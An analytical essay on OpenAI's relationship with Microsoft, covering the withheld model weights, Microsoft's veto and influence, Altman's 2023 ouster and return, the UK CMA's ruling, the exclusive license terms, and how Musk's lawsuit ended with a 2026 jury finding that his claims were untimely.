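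Despite the email, OpenAI may have been sincere about misuse in 2020. By October 2022 anyone with enough hardware could download BLOOM, and OpenAI had watched people use GPT-3 for two years, so it could reasonably have decided that a small model of similar ability was safe to publish. But Altman gave the board competitive reasons for a release. Competition probably mattered in 2020 too, when keeping the weights private helped OpenAI commercially.

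OpenAI's leaders had different views on this. In texts from 2022 that Heath quotes, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, also mentioned reducing competition, but she wanted to bring the technology to as many people as possible. She wrote that rushing out a model because Stability was about to publish one was "not in line at all with my motivations".

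OpenAI did not release the model that Altman had proposed. It did publish the weights of more specialized systems in these years, including CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead with open models, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. That August OpenAI released GPT OSS (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025), its first open language models since GPT-2 nearly six years earlier. The larger one has about 120 billion parameters and is much more capable than GPT-3. OpenAI still does not release the weights of its best models, including the GPT-6 models it launched in the autumn of 2026, and offers access to these models through ChatGPT and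 the API.

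## Whether Microsoft came to control OpenAI

When Musk wrote that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI, he could have meant several things. Microsoft might have had legal control, with the power to appoint most of OpenAI's directors or give it orders. It might have had a veto over OpenAI's largest decisions without the power to make them. Or OpenAI might have relied on Microsoft so heavily for money and computers that it could seldom refuse what Microsoft wanted. In September 2020 Microsoft had a veto, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computers, but Microsoft did not have legal control.

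### What Microsoft could block

The nonprofit's board ran OpenAI, and no Microsoft director ever sat on it. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" there, as GeekWire reported. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated the partnership, noted in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that the companies' 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint one director to the nonprofit's board. That director could not have outvoted the others. Microsoft never used this right, and the 2023 agreements left it out.

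Microsoft's veto over major decisions was more useful. In an internal memo of June 2019, OpenAI listed "Major Decisions" that its investors had to approve, including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the investors, weighted by how much each had invested. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, so none of these decisions could be approved without Microsoft.

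Large investors often have vetoes like this, and Microsoft could not use it to tell OpenAI what to research. The veto became powerful in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shares but must also pursue a public purpose. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on this conversion, and Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered it. OpenAI therefore had to reach terms with Microsoft, which held 27% of the new company after the conversion.

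### Money and computers

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns did little to limit Microsoft's interest in its profits. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion investment. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to earn more by selling Azure computing power to OpenAI.

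Some people at Microsoft had foreseen a complaint much like Musk's. In March 2018 Kevin Scott, who later announced the GPT-3 license, learned that OpenAI was planning a commercial venture and wondered whether its big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

Microsoft executives discussed Musk's post at a meeting in October 2020, a few weeks after it appeared. The judge in Musk's lawsuit quoted notes of the meeting in a January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The executives did not want "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" (presumably OpenAI). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

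GeekWire described this as a discussion of the perception that Microsoft effectively owned OpenAI. That may be right, since the executives seem to have been worried about appearances, but the quoted words do not mention a perception, and the notes are too fragmentary to settle the question. An executive's loose remark also cannot give Microsoft a legal right it did not have. The notes do suggest that Microsoft's leaders took Musk's accusation seriously.

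In February 2021, while negotiating Microsoft's next investment, Altman wrote to its executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". That remark alone is weak evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, because founders say such things to investors. But he also wrote that OpenAI was happy to "move significantly" from the proposed terms, and Microsoft invested another $2 billion the following month.

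Mira Murati's evidence is stronger, because it concerns what OpenAI did. Her notes from 2022 record that the goal people at OpenAI cited most often that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach this figure to justify Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales staff. OpenAI was no longer free of financial pressure, regardless of who appointed its board, because it had picked its main goal for the year to satisfy its largest investor.

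Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency" by letting OpenAI develop so much of its core technology, GeekWire reported from the trial. In April 2022 he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. But Microsoft could rely on its many other products, while OpenAI had no other source of computing power on that scale.

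### The week the board fired Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not consult Microsoft, which had by then agreed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott to warn them 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. This is hard to reconcile with legal control, since a company that controlled the board would have known about the plan and could have stopped it.

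But the board was unable to keep Altman out. Over the weekend Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to employ him and anyone who followed him, at a cost that Nadella later put at roughly $25 billion. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to move there unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On 21 November OpenAI announced that he would return and that new directors would replace most of the old ones.

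The CMA read internal documents from both companies and judged Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but gave the staff and executives much of the credit. This seems fair, since Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign easy to carry out, but the staff had other places to go. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors.

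Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors looks worse. Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott replied "Strong strong no" about a candidate. The trial revealed that Nadella had opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had sat on Amazon's board. Neither joined OpenAI's board. Nadella testified that he objected because both had ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. That is a sensible concern for an investor, but it has no bearing on whether either would have overseen a charity well.

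Nadella also testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board was free to ignore it. Smith thought it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, but Summers became a director anyway. Although Microsoft had no vote, Altman asked its executives about the nonprofit's proposed directors before settling on Summers: "can you guys live with it?"

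### The British regulator's test

The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023 because of Microsoft's role in Altman's return. British merger law distinguishes between "material influence" over a company's policy, which an investor can have through a veto, and "de facto control", the ability to determine that policy. On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and now had a high level of it, but did not control the company. The partnership therefore did not count as a merger that the CMA could review.

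The CMA had evidence both for and against the view that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI made a deal with Apple, raised money from new investors, and arranged to get some of its computing power from suppliers other than Microsoft.

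TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics suspected political pressure. Foxglove, a campaign group, said big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. It counts against this explanation that the CMA declined to investigate the partnership in February 2023 for nearly the same reason, namely that Microsoft had probably had material influence since July 2019 and the new agreements had not changed this.

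Microsoft admitted during the investigation that it had material influence over OpenAI. The admission did it little harm, because by then the CMA was too late to review influence that Microsoft had acquired in 2019. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even that much influence, but in September 2024 it changed its account and gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI was trying to loosen the partnership around then, which gave it a motive to complain, but in 2023 it had also had a motive to play down Microsoft's influence.

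The decision is good evidence that Microsoft did not run OpenAI in 2025, but weaker evidence about earlier years, because the CMA relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computers. The CMA also asked who decided OpenAI's commercial policy, and a charity can drift from its mission to please a funder even if the funder makes none of its decisions.

### What became of the exclusive license

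The judge's January 2026 ruling gives much of the detail that the companies left out in 2020. She wrote that OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license in July 2019 to commercialize one of its models for one year, "during which the model could not be open source". She did not name the model, but it was very probably GPT-3, the only one the companies announced as exclusively licensed under that partnership.

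If so, the license was narrower than the announcements suggested, because the exclusivity was to last only a year. It was also more restrictive, because OpenAI had promised Microsoft not to publish the model's weights during that year. OpenAI made that promise before it had finished training GPT-3 and could test how dangerous the model was. It may well have feared misuse too, but safety cannot have been the only reason it kept GPT-3 private after September 2020, since a contract required it to.

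The companies replaced these terms in March 2021, and Microsoft's rights grew with each investment until 2025.

| Date | What Microsoft put in or received | What its license covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Invested $1 billion | One model, exclusively, for one year |
| March 2021 | Invested $2 billion | Wider rights to commercialize OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | Invested $10 billion | Almost all of OpenAI's technology, exclusively, but not AGI |
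| October 2025 | Received a 27% stake | Rights guaranteed until 2032, even if OpenAI achieves AGI |
| April 2026 | No new investment reported | The license stops being exclusive |

Even under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI kept the same rights as Microsoft, and both could sell products based on the models, subject to restrictions. But OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure, so customers could not get them through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

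In 2020, MIT Technology Review correctly predicted further exclusive licenses, but it expected them to cover particular models. Within 28 months, Microsoft had an exclusive license to nearly everything OpenAI made, so the objection about concentrated power was much stronger by 2023.

OpenAI then regained some of its freedom to use other cloud providers. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing power, except for the API, in return for a right of first refusal. It also gave up that right in October 2025, though OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Six days after that deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. The 2026 amendment let OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud.

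Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology until 2032, but it can no longer stop OpenAI from licensing that technology to others. Microsoft also owns shares in OpenAI, whose returns have been uncapped since October 2025, and receives part of OpenAI's revenue. GeekWire, citing The Information, reported that these revenue payments would stop at $38 billion.

### Musk's post in court

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024 and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by misusing money he gave for a specific charitable purpose, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that there was enough evidence to send the claim against Microsoft to trial, citing Scott's 2018 email and the October 2020 notes.

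The defense then used Musk's post against him. The law gave him a limited time to sue, counted from when he knew or should have known of the wrong. For the claim against Microsoft, he had to show that this date fell after 14 November 2021, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported. For the claim that OpenAI had breached the trust, the cutoff was in August 2021. His post saying that Microsoft had captured OpenAI was from September 2020, before both cutoffs. Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen ended his closing argument by telling the jury, "Just remember the tweet," according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026).

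Musk answered that Altman had reassured him in the texts that followed the post. The Ringer (2026) reported that Musk described his understanding as developing in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. According to the judge's pretrial ruling, Musk's position was that he discovered the full extent of the wrong only in 2023, when OpenAI announced the $10 billion deal.

This argument had some merit. Microsoft's $2 billion investment of March 2021 came after the post and stayed secret until 2023. The judge also found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the specifics of the profit cap, or that the nonprofit had moved "substantially all" of its assets into the for-profit company. But the deadline to sue did not depend on Musk knowing every detail. He was a major donor, and by the time he said publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, he already had good reason to investigate.

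Microsoft also used Nadella's testimony. Its lawyer asked him whether Musk had contacted him to object to the 2019 partnership, the 2020 license or the 2023 investment. Nadella said no to each, and added that he and Musk had each other's phone numbers. The testimony shows only that Musk did not complain to Nadella personally. Musk had objected to the license in public and to Altman in private, and Nadella knew it, since he had discussed Musk's view with colleagues in October 2020.

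Microsoft's two main defenses were in some tension, but both could be true. It argued that the post proved Musk knew of the alleged wrong in 2020, and also that Microsoft knew of no breach, although its executives had discussed his view. Musk would have known about any conditions he had set on his donations, while Microsoft's lawyers said that nobody had told the company of any.

### What the jury decided

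Michigan Public (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims as untimely. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that she would also issue a written ruling.

The verdict does not settle whether the license broke OpenAI's mission, because the jurors never considered that question. As Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, they found that the deadline barred the claims of breach of trust and unjust enrichment. Under the verdict form's instructions, they then skipped every other question, including whether OpenAI had breached a trust and whether Microsoft had helped. They answered no questions about Microsoft, so it is unknown whether Cohen's argument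 about the post persuaded them. They could have relied instead on the draft terms for the capped-profit company that Altman sent Musk in August 2018.

Both sides have overstated the result in their own favor. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told The American Lawyer that the same evidence showed Musk's claims to be both late and without merit, and that "the jury agreed", but the jury found only that they were late. Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality", which roughly describes what the jury decided. He also said that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but no court has found that.

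Even in a full verdict, the jurors would have decided a somewhat different question, which was whether Musk attached conditions to his donations and whether OpenAI broke them. OpenAI could have won because Musk set no conditions, even if it had broken its promises to the public. It could also have lost because of its later restructuring, with the GPT-3 license having almost no effect on the outcome.

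Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult because when he should have known of the wrong is a question of fact. "There's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Antitrust claims by Musk and his company xAI, and OpenAI's claims against them, were still before her court, so Musk asked her for permission to appeal before she resolved the rest of the case. As of 22 May 2026, OpenAI was opposing that request.
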